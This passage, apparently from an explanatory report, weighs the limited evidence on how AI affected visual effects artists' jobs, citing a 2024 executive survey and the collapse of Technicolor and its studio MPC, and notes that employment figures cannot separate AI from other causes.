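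There is little evidence about effects artists in particular. Prof G Media cites a 2024 survey in which 75% of entertainment executives said their companies had used AI to cut jobs in work such as crowd scenes and visual effects. That shows the cuts were widespread two years before *Apex*, but not how many people lost their jobs, and some executives may have credited AI with cuts they would have made anyway. Effects companies were also struggling for other reasons. Technicolor, which owned the large effects studio MPC, collapsed in early 2025 after failing to find new investors. An artist who lost a job there and can't find another in 2026 may be out of work because of the weak market, work moving abroad, AI, or all three, and the employment figures don't separate these causes.
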